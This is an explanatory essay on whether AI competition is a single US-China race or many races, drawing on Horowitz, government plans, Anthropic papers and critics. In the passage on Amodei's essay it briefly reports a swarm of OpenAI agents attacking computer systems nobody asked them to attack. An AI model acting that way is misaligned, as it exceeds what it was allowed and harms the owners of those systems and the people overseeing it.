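# Is AI competition one race or many? The spread of dual-use software and the role of private investment

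## What would make AI competition one race or many?

Competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is the rivalry among states, companies and armed forces to build the most capable AI systems and put them to use. Political leaders often describe it as a race between the United States and China. In September 2018, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *The Algorithms of August* that an AI arms race was coming but was unlikely to be a face-off between those two countries. Horowitz instead predicted "many AI arms races", as countries, and sometimes violent non-state groups, developed or borrowed algorithms for their own purposes. Two governments could in principle slow a single race by agreement, but if there are many races, their agreement would leave most of the competitors unbound. A country that came second might also lose little, whereas losing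 a single race could be a lasting defeat.

The language of a race took hold in 2017. That July, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI plan that called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Six weeks later, in a lesson that opened the Russian school year, President Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017). The United States later restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek nonetheless released R1, a language model that rivalled American ones, and Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*,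 2026). That July the Trump administration declared in its *AI Action Plan* that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance". By September 2026 the tone had shifted a little. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions again. Days later, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, Bessent insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

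### How models are made and how they spread

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a user's input. Developers usually start with random weights and then train the model. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in each prediction, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the model has to predict the next word. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Running the model is a separate, simpler process in which the computer applies the procedure to a new input without changing the weights.

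Training and running a model both need compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the longer academic article behind the prediction of many races, Horowitz pointed out that a more complex algorithm takes more hardware to train, but that the finished algorithm can run elsewhere on far less. That is still broadly true of a single copy, although serving a leading model to millions of people takes whole data centres. The finished weights are a computer file. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter. Much of the dispute over the number of races is about whether the high cost of creating a model matters more than the low cost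 of copying it.

AI is both a dual-use and a general-purpose technology. A dual-use technology has civilian and military uses, as a large rocket does when it can carry either a satellite or a warhead. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across most of an economy and has no single purpose. Horowitz gives the example of image recognition software, which can tag holiday photographs or identify products in a shop, and which Project Maven, a US military programme, uses to sort through drone video. Stealth technology, by contrast, makes aircraft hard to detect by radar and has almost no demand outside the armed forces.

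This difference affects diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who first have it to other countries, firms or groups. Technologies spread when companies sell products abroad or imitate one another, when researchers publish, and when spies steal secrets. The faster a technology spreads, the sooner rivals can match it and the smaller the first-mover advantage, the benefit of having it before they do. Railways gave nineteenth-century armies a new ability to mass and move troops. But merchants also wanted railways for freight, and so many countries built dense networks that, as Horowitz notes, no state could easily keep an advantage in them. Stealth spread slowly because it had no commercial market, cost a great deal and was hard to build. Horowitz calls it an outlier even among military technologies. Being first is worth less when there are many fast followers, countries or firms that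 match a leader's advance soon after it appears. An army or company with access to a technology must still adopt it, that is, put it to effective use.

### Four conditions for a single race

AI competition would be one race between two sides only if four conditions held. The sides would need a common goal, or they would just be moving quickly in different directions. Two contestants would have to be far ahead of the rest. A lead would have to last, because otherwise nobody could win. And governments would have to direct the effort, since a contest among companies is not obviously a contest between the states where they are based.

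The race to the Moon met all four conditions, and the Trump administration compared AI competition to it in 2025. It wrote in its Action Plan that the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, reproduces the passage with comments by CNAS analysts.

The race to the Moon had a finish line that everyone could see, and the United States chose it. On 25 May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. Apollo 11 landed there on 20 July 1969. According to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, Kennedy wanted a programme that the United States had a strong chance of completing before the Soviet Union, and he settled on a landing because the country had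 a potential lead in that area.

AI competition has no agreed finish line. China's 2017 plan sets a date, but its goals range from an AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan to better public services and stronger national defence. The American plan promises global standards, economic benefits and security. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that those who want the United States to stay in front have not said which capabilities count, how large the lead must be or how many years it must last. The best candidate for a finish line is an AI so generally capable that whoever had it first could lock in economic or military dominance. Horowitz (2018) called this a potential "end point" to competition but thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead before others caught up. AI has advanced a long way since then, and the question is open again. Whether the two sides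 are competing for the same prize therefore depends largely on whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

The space race had two serious contestants in 1961. The Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit on 12 April, the United States sent Alan Shepard on a short suborbital flight on 5 May, and no third country was close to sending anyone. The serious contestants in AI are harder to count. Horowitz placed the United States and China furthest ahead but thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or at least fast followers. He also thought the field would stay small if training the best systems cost more than companies in most countries could afford. Whether two countries can stay well ahead of the others therefore depends mainly on the need for chips.

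A lead in a race is real if rivals cannot copy it quickly, even if the leader eventually loses. Kennedy admitted to Congress that the Soviet Union's large rocket engines gave it "many months of lead-time", and he expected more Soviet successes. The Americans had no quick way to copy that lead, and they took eight years to develop their own engines and spacecraft. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon, and no other country landed a person there in the following half-century. Whether a lead in AI is similarly hard to copy depends on how quickly a capability that appears in one country spreads to others, whether through published weights, imitation or theft. If that takes only a few months, a government can be ahead on any given day without gaining a lasting advantage.

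Government direction was the plainest feature of the Moon race. Kennedy asked for 531 million dollars for the 1962 fiscal year and estimated that the programme would need a further seven to nine billion over the next five years. He warned that it might draw scientists, engineers and materials away from other important work, and said that it would be better not to go at all than to go half way. According to NASA, the only American undertakings of comparable scope were the Panama Canal in peacetime and the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Private firms took part in the Moon programme as contractors working towards the state's goal, whereas AI companies mostly set their own goals. Even China's 2017 AI plan lists "market-dominant" among its basic principles and leaves the choice of technical route largely to companies, with the state in charge of planning, guidance and security.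 Whether governments direct AI development as they directed the Moon race depends on who pays for it and how much control governments have over the firms that do the work.

These conditions don't have to occur together. Two countries might stay far ahead of everyone else for a decade while neither led the other for more than a few months. Governments might also take charge of a technology whose benefits then spread widely. Horowitz preferred to compare AI competition to the rivalry in steel, chemicals, petroleum and electricity in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which is at the opposite extreme from the Moon race. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States all competed in these industries without a particular finish line.

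### Three disagreements about the word

People who object to the phrase "AI arms race" may do so for different reasons. Horowitz objected to the singular, because he expected several arms races involving many countries rather than a single race between the United States and China.

Other critics deny that the competition is an arms race, meaning a rivalry in which states build up military power abnormally fast in response to each other. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and now executive vice president of CNAS, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", a contest over which military can make good use of the technology. He noted that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. John Mecklin wrote in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (2019), an introduction to an issue of the *Bulletin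 of the Atomic Scientists*, that the comparison with the nuclear arms race misleads because AI is many technologies, most of whose uses are probably not military. Neither argument settles how many races there are. Even if Scharre is right about the defence budget, the two countries could still be racing in commerce or science.

Keeping the military question separate has a practical purpose. Haydn Belfield and a co-author warned in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that a government that believes it is in a race may arm in ways that poorly suit its actual situation. They argued that the history of nuclear competition shows that fears of a race can be overblown.

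A more basic objection is to the word "race" itself. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts grants that the people involved are going fast and say they are racing. But Grace argues that while each runner in a race benefits from going faster, it is unclear whether this is true of AI, even for a runner who cares about nobody else. Someone who agrees with Grace could accept that two rivals are far ahead and that their governments are in charge, and still think both rivals are making a mistake.

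Liu and Widder go further and argue that commentary creates the race rather than describing it. They compared what US officials, Chinese state media and users of two online forums, Reddit and its Chinese counterpart Zhihu, wrote about DeepSeek in the months after its release. The company had trained R1 on chips whose performance Nvidia had reduced to comply with US export rules. American officials took the model's success as evidence that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua took it as proof that the controls had failed. In Liu and Widder's account, claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which politicians then cite as proof of the race. The study is good evidence that officials interpret events to fit what they already believe. It is weaker evidence that no rivalry exists, since export controls and China's effort to do without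 American chips are real measures that each government takes with the other in mind.

Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, concedes that the technological rivalry is real but argues that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. If each side assumes that restraint will let the other move ahead, both will see speeding up as the rational choice. Horowitz saw an advantage in the same effect. He thought comparing AI to the space race was imprecise, but that the comparison could still help the United States if it pushed the bureaucracy to act and made companies and the public pay attention.

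## Why do some see a single race between the United States and China?

The fullest statements of the single-race view come from the US government and from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In a statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump wrote that competitors were racing to exploit AI and that the United States had to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, which includes chips, data centres, models and the companies that build products on them, to set global standards and gain other benefits. A foreign ministry or hospital that builds its systems on American chips and models will find it expensive to switch later, so early sales can give the United States lasting influence. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed orders to promote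 exports of American AI and to speed up permits for data centres.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the argument in more detail. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and armies by 2028, and it regards China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to build the most advanced models. It believes that American models are at least several months ahead and that the gap would be wider if Chinese laboratories did not get around US chip controls. It says they do this by smuggling chips, by renting them in data centres abroad, and by distillation (training their own models on the outputs of American ones). If Washington closed these routes, the paper argues, American laboratories might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lead would then reinforce itself, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments produce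 better algorithms, and better models help to build their successors.

Anthropic wants such a lead mainly for military and political reasons. It writes that strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) see "intelligentization", the spread of AI through China's armed forces, as the way to catch up with the US military and eventually surpass it. The PLA already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic illustrates the stakes with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built that model first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Anthropic also fears that AI will let authoritarian rulers carry out surveillance and repression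 without relying on large numbers of people.

On this view, a close contest would be dangerous too, because companies would rush their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China does not match the newest American models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the rules. In the worse one, Chinese models are a few months behind, China deploys them faster than its rivals, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer markets.

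Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used similar premises to argue for going more slowly. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two for safety research, before models became critically powerful, could greatly reduce the risk. But he would let American companies slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the CCP. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

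The lead thus limits how long American companies acting alone can delay for the sake of caution. If it is only several months, they cannot take the year or two that Amodei would like. That helps to explain why he asks the United States both to keep its chip controls and to seek coordination with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) repeats both requests.

### Facts and forecasts

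The argument in these texts is that the United States and China are far ahead of other countries, that whichever of them leads will set standards and gain military power, and that China already acts as though it is racing. On this view, the main danger for the United States is falling behind.

The models of spring 2026 support the claim that two countries are far ahead. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, three Chinese companies had models of nearly equal strength, all some way behind the newest American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag at several months or more, while the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports an American advantage of only 2.7 per cent. Both figures could be right, since a lag of several months can appear as a small difference in a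 score.

The claim that the leader will set standards and gain military power is a forecast. Bauschard objects that the United States might have the best model for difficult mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters militarily when it creates a specific gap, such as a cyberattack that the other side can neither detect nor recover from. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained units, which a better model does not provide. Anthropic predicts that a government could field a new capability in targeting or hacking within "weeks, not years", but its supporting examples are of Chinese procurement, not of weapons fielded at that speed. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, compares the company's confidence to religious dogma. That criticism fits this prediction better than it fits Anthropic's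 figures on chips.

The view that falling behind is the main danger combines a forecast with a judgement about which risks are worst. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. Bauschard calls Amodei inconsistent for warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it will obey whichever state builds it. The criticism is only partly fair, because one reason Amodei fears a Chinese lead is that Chinese developers might lose control of their systems. Bauschard argues more convincingly that a very large American lead would also be dangerous. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that, if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan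 or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

### How Chinese official texts describe the contest

The most disputed factual question is whether China acts as though it is racing. Its 2017 plan used the language of competition, but later plans read differently. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, points out that China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. In an article for the *People's Daily*, China's economic planning agency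 compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

State media are more combative. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Liu and Widder report, the news agency Xinhua described it as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. Xinhua also accused the United States of trying to strangle Chinese industry. In August 2026, *Washington's acute AI paradox*, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, responded to the American complaint about distillation by accusing the United States of distilling Chinese models. It also complained that allegations against China need no proof to shape American opinion. These articles present the rivalry as real, but mostly as resistance to American containment.

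China's actions are better evidence of its intentions than its published plans, because a government with a secret programme would not announce it. Transformer found no concerted move to bring the country's compute under central control, which a state effort to reach AGI would probably require. Anthropic, however, points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors, and Brookings notes that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Together, these findings are good evidence that China is competing for industrial strength, military power and independence from American chips, but weak evidence that the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI first. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say that they aim to reach AGI.

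### Who gains from the story

Many of the people who describe AI as a race with China also profit from the description. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors.

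Defence suppliers made the same argument when they asked for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling him that America "must win the AI war".

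The argument has been just as useful to opponents of regulation. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It raised over 100 million dollars to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

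Companies that see the same race also favor opposite policies, and each company's policy would help its own business. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, which would weaken its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, took a similar view and defined victory as a world that runs on American technology.

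Anthropic's calls for caution have drawn the same suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to sell shares to the public, and talking of a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. A leading company has less to fear from limits on the pace of development than one that is trying to catch up. The previous July, according to Semafor's *AI is driving geopolitical instability, officials warn* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful Chinese models in the United States, where those models compete with their own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that a race to AGI does exist, but mostly among American companies.

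This record clearly shows how companies used the idea of a race, but it is less clear that they caused the policies. The Biden administration imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022, which cost Nvidia sales. Transformer traces the controls to officials and research centres worried about advanced AI, several of them with links to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had also given OpenAI 30 million dollars. One of those officials, Tarun Chhabra, later went to work for Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Such moves between government and industry give reason for suspicion, although people also take jobs with organisations they already agree with. Transformer also has a stake, since its main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving,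 as the article discloses, and one of the author's collaborators has called the race for dominance a "dangerous fiction".

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines what follows if the race is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained is worth more to national security than anything oversight could prevent. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it.

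Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if speed brings a lasting lead, if rules slow innovation a great deal, and if the faster country ends up safer. He rejects all three assumptions. He writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, much as environmental standards pushed car makers towards better products. Unregulated models would give a country's enemies tools for propaganda, hacking and biological weapons.

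The shrinking gap is Abiri's best evidence. His comparison with cars is weaker, because car makers had years to adapt, whereas people who fear losing an AI race worry about months. Even if he is right on every point, he has refuted an argument for deregulation but hasn't shown that there is no race. One can believe in the race and still want rules, as Amodei does. His November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

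### Four readings of one chip

Liu and Widder compared official texts and forum posts about DeepSeek, following three themes: sovereignty, scale and openness. Each theme connects a physical thing to a political story. The physical thing is the chip for sovereignty, the data centre for scale and the file of model weights for openness.

Officials and state media argued over what the Nvidia chip proved about export controls, while Reddit users connected the chip with Nvidia's share price, after the company lost nearly 600 billion dollars in market value on 27 January 2025. On the forum Zhihu, engineers who cheered DeepSeek also noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. They were proud of the model but did not share Xinhua's view that the American blockade had failed.

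R1 performed well with a small fraction of the compute that observers assumed its American rivals had used, which might have led officials to ask whether they needed so many data centres. Surprisingly, neither government gave up its belief in scale, and American officials treated efficient Chinese models as another reason to build quickly. If an official took R1's success as proof that the chip controls needed tightening, but would have taken its failure as proof that they worked, no result could have counted against the controls.

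The study is a limited guide to opinion. Reddit and Zhihu users who discuss language models are mostly technology enthusiasts, a summary of the dominant view in each source leaves out those who disagreed, and the study covers only one episode. Still, it suggests that officials talk about a race more than people who follow the technology closely do.

### Can an interested party be right?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia have commercial motives for what they say, so their claims should be checked against other sources, though they may still be true. Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations, which have no models to sell, support some of these claims, as both place Chinese laboratories close behind American ones. But the argument depends mostly on forecasts, which are harder to check.

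A false belief about a rival can also lead both sides into a real race. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) compares today's fears to the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Vagle argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread what Beijing can do. In the missile case, the United States was actually ahead but expanded its missile force anyway, and the Soviet Union went on to build up its own.

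Something similar may be happening with chips. American officials read China's 2017 plan as a challenge and later restricted chip exports. China has since tried harder to do without American chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in 2026, to run on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, reportedly at Beijing's direction. But the American controls cannot fully explain China's effort, because, as Anthropic notes, China launched its main semiconductor programmes years before them.

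Race talk in one country may also weaken caution in the other. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and nobody has measured the effect.

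The process does not yet resemble the Cold War. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI is not yet subject to the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The evidence so far supports the view that the two governments are rivals who respond to each other, especially over chips. It does not show that both are racing to build AGI, and records of lobbying and rhetoric cannot show whether the first to build it would dominate the other.

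Anthropic is wary of the word "race", which it thinks falsely suggests a finish line. It prefers to describe an ongoing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It considers capability the most important, but accepts that China could have slightly weaker models and still come out ahead by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply to the rest of the world.

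## Why do others see many races?

People who see many races usually start from the nature of the technology rather than the rivalry between two governments. Michael Horowitz's two 2018 texts are still the fullest version of the argument. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* classes AI as an enabling technology, one that improves many others, like electricity or the combustion engine, whereas a missile has one purpose. It describes three broad military uses for AI: steering vehicles and aircraft without a human operator, interpreting information such as drone video, and helping commanders plan and coordinate operations. These are different products, so a country may be ahead in one and behind in another.

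A paper on international security that OpenAI posted argues that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Its examples include the marine chronometer, a commercial navigation instrument that let European navies reach countries they previously could not threaten. Horowitz's argument addresses how many countries can compete and how long a lead lasts, but not how much is at stake.

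### From software to many contestants

A trained algorithm is software. Horowitz used the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted American armed drone. A version that flew itself would look the same from the outside and differ only in its program. Aircraft carriers spread slowly because few countries can afford to build one, but an air force that already has suitable drones could gain a new ability by copying a file.

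Commercial demand speeds up the copying, because profits attract imitators. In 2015 Google released TensorFlow, its software for building AI systems, to the public, and some researchers published their methods because they thought openness would make AI safer. The shorter essay, which CNAS reproduces in part, adds that private investment in AI in North America in 2016 was more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes. Because the government does not pay for most of this work, it cannot easily decide who sees it.

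If copying is quick, leads are short and there is room for many contestants. Horowitz thought many countries would also want to compete. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, often struggle to recruit soldiers and would like machines to do some of the soldiers' work. Democracies hope to lose fewer soldiers, while autocrats who distrust their own people may prefer to rely on algorithms. South Korea had already developed a semi-autonomous weapon to guard its border with the North. In the essay on the CNAS site, Horowitz concluded that more governments would have a stake in regulating AI, but more would also have reasons to go their own way.

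The weakest step in the argument is the claim that "AI is software—not hardware," which the essay states without qualification. Horowitz is more careful in the article about the hardware that training needs. If few companies could afford it, he wrote, advances would spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. The prediction of many contestants therefore depends on the price of compute, which nobody could forecast in 2018.

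### Adoption capacity theory

A country that can obtain a technology may still fail to use it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) proposed adoption capacity theory to explain how military innovations spread. A state that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the fewer states can adopt it and the longer the pioneer's advantage lasts.

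The money needed to adopt an innovation depends on the unit cost of its hardware and whether the underlying technology has a commercial market. An innovation is organisationally demanding if it changes what a force regards as its main task or threatens the people with the most status, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

An innovation that is expensive but needs little reorganisation helps the strongest states, as nuclear weapons did, while one that is cheap but disruptive to existing organisations can help newcomers. According to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz uses this reasoning to explain why al-Qaeda took up suicide bombing and the older Provisional IRA did not.

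The theory needs some adjustment to fit AI. It concerns major changes in how forces fight, and in 2018 no military had yet used AI in a way that Horowitz would count as such a change. He expected the financial demand to depend largely on compute and commercial interest. The organisational demand varies from one use to another. A program that sorts drone video, as in Project Maven, threatens nobody's career. Swarms of cheap drones could make expensive crewed aircraft look obsolete and lower the standing of their pilots. The same air force might adopt the video program quickly and resist the swarms for years. Two armed forces with identical models could therefore be in several separate contests.

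Adoption capacity is easier to recognise afterwards than to measure beforehand. Anyone can compare budgets, but it may not be clear that a force can reorganise until it has done so. Horowitz admits that a related argument, which attributes success to a military's culture, risks becoming circular for this reason.

### Dual-use and military-exclusive AI

Horowitz used the theory to work out two scenarios. In one, the AI that matters in war is dual-use and comes mostly from civilian companies. Capabilities spread quickly, and the military gap narrows between the United States and China and between other countries. If many armed forces have systems of similar quality, they may compete on quantity, for example by fielding more drones. They may also compete on tactics, as in 1940, when Germany beat Britain and France by better combining the tanks, radios and aircraft that all three had.

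In the other scenario, the important applications are military-exclusive, meaning they depend on military research and have no close commercial counterpart. Horowitz's main candidate was software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Military systems also have to withstand hacking, deception and electronic attack much more than shopping software does, and some of their parts depend on classified information. A rival would have to steal such a system or work out how it functions by observing it.

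First-mover advantages would be larger in this second case, and the serious competition would be among the United States, China and Russia. Most other countries would fall further behind, while the order among the strongest could change. Horowitz imagined China's military shifting the balance of power in the Asia-Pacific by developing battle-management software sooner than the United States, or by being more willing to use it.

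Horowitz did not say which scenario would hold, writing that it was "hard to know the answer at present" and that both were worth examining. The essay's confident forecast of many arms races fits the dual-use scenario much better than the military-exclusive one, in which there might be only three serious competitors.

He also did not think many races would be safer than one. If advances spread slowly, each state fears that a rival will gain a lead it cannot copy, and if they spread quickly, each state has to hurry to keep up. Both cases create a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond. AI makes the problem worse because states cannot easily see how far a rival's software has come, as they could with an aircraft carrier being built in a shipyard, so they are likely to assume the worst.

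Developments since 2018 support parts of both scenarios. Horowitz wrote about narrow AI, programs that each do one task, which he expected to matter most for the next two decades, but general models arrived much sooner. He thought that combat swarms would need abilities that commercial programs might lack, yet Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial models to coordinate swarms. These purchases are evidence for the dual-use scenario, although they do not prove that the models work in combat.

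Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at hacking, is harder to classify because it is commercial but was released only to selected partners. A commercial technology can spread slowly if its owner sells access and keeps the weights. Horowitz's scenarios link commercial origin to fast copying, but that link is weaker for the most capable models. Jessica Brandt and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations still treat the outcome as uncertain. They are studying how the balance of power would change if the ability to build frontier models stayed concentrated or if it spread.

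### Steel and chemicals instead of the Moon

The dual-use scenario explains why Horowitz preferred a comparison with the industries of around 1900. Two governments ran the race to the Moon for national purposes, and the economic benefits were a by-product. Countries competed in steel, chemicals, petroleum and electricity for economic gain. They wanted new industries, better versions of their old ones, and leading companies based at home. Several countries could succeed at once. Germany became the centre of the dye industry while the United States became the largest producer of steel, and neither result ended the competition.

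Coming second in such an industry is often tolerable. Horowitz wrote that a lead in commercially driven AI would have "unclear implications for relative power" if a rival was close enough to be a fast follower. The Soviet Union gained little from coming second in the race to land people on the Moon, but a country that trails by a few months in AI can still build profitable companies and equip its army.

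Horowitz's analogy is good evidence against a single finish line, but it does not rule out an arms race in some part of AI. A broad commercial rivalry with many participants can contain a narrow and dangerous arms race between two of them. Before 1914, for example, Britain and Germany competed both in steel and in building battleships from it.

More recent work gives some support to the idea of many contestants. Chatham House (2026) observes that governments are starting to prioritise "sovereign AI", meaning systems under their own control, and are forming closer partnerships with domestic technology companies. It thinks this could eventually produce a larger number of competing, politically aligned blocs. It also suggests that a fall in the value of AI companies could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones, allowing smaller countries to compete by using AI well. Both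 are forecasts, and a country can announce a sovereign AI programme long before it has a competitive model.

### Many contests between the same two countries

Other writers use "many races" in a different sense. They accept that the United States and China are the main contestants but think the two are competing in several things at once. Colin Kahl, head of policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND made this case in *The Real AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, July 2025). Their summary, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, lists five races. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, describes three in *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026).

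| Race in Kahl and Mitre | What the two countries compete to do | Who is ahead, according to Kahl and Mitre | Closest race in Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Build the most capable models | The United States, narrowly | Efficiency |
| National security | Put AI to use in armed forces and intelligence agencies | China has a structural advantage | None |
| Economy | Spread AI through industry and services | China in manufacturing, the United States in software | Physical integration |
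| Global technology | Supply other countries with chips, data centres, models and standards | Contested, with China active where American firms invest little | Adoption |
| Race to the bottom | Move faster by neglecting safety | Both lose | None |

In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a conversation with Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment, Kahl put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. China was ahead in factory automation. It installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000. China already runs "dark factories", which need no lights because almost nobody works in them. China's ageing population makes automation easier for its government to accept, whereas Kahl expects lost jobs to become a major issue in American elections.

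In the contest over global technology, the country with the best model may not win everywhere. American companies go where they can find rich customers, plentiful energy or a large market. Kahl described the Chinese alternative as AI "in a box". Chinese companies offer models and chips that are good enough, and they can also build the data centre, its power supply and the road to it, with government subsidies where the project would otherwise be unprofitable. A poor country might sensibly accept that offer even if it thought the American model was better.

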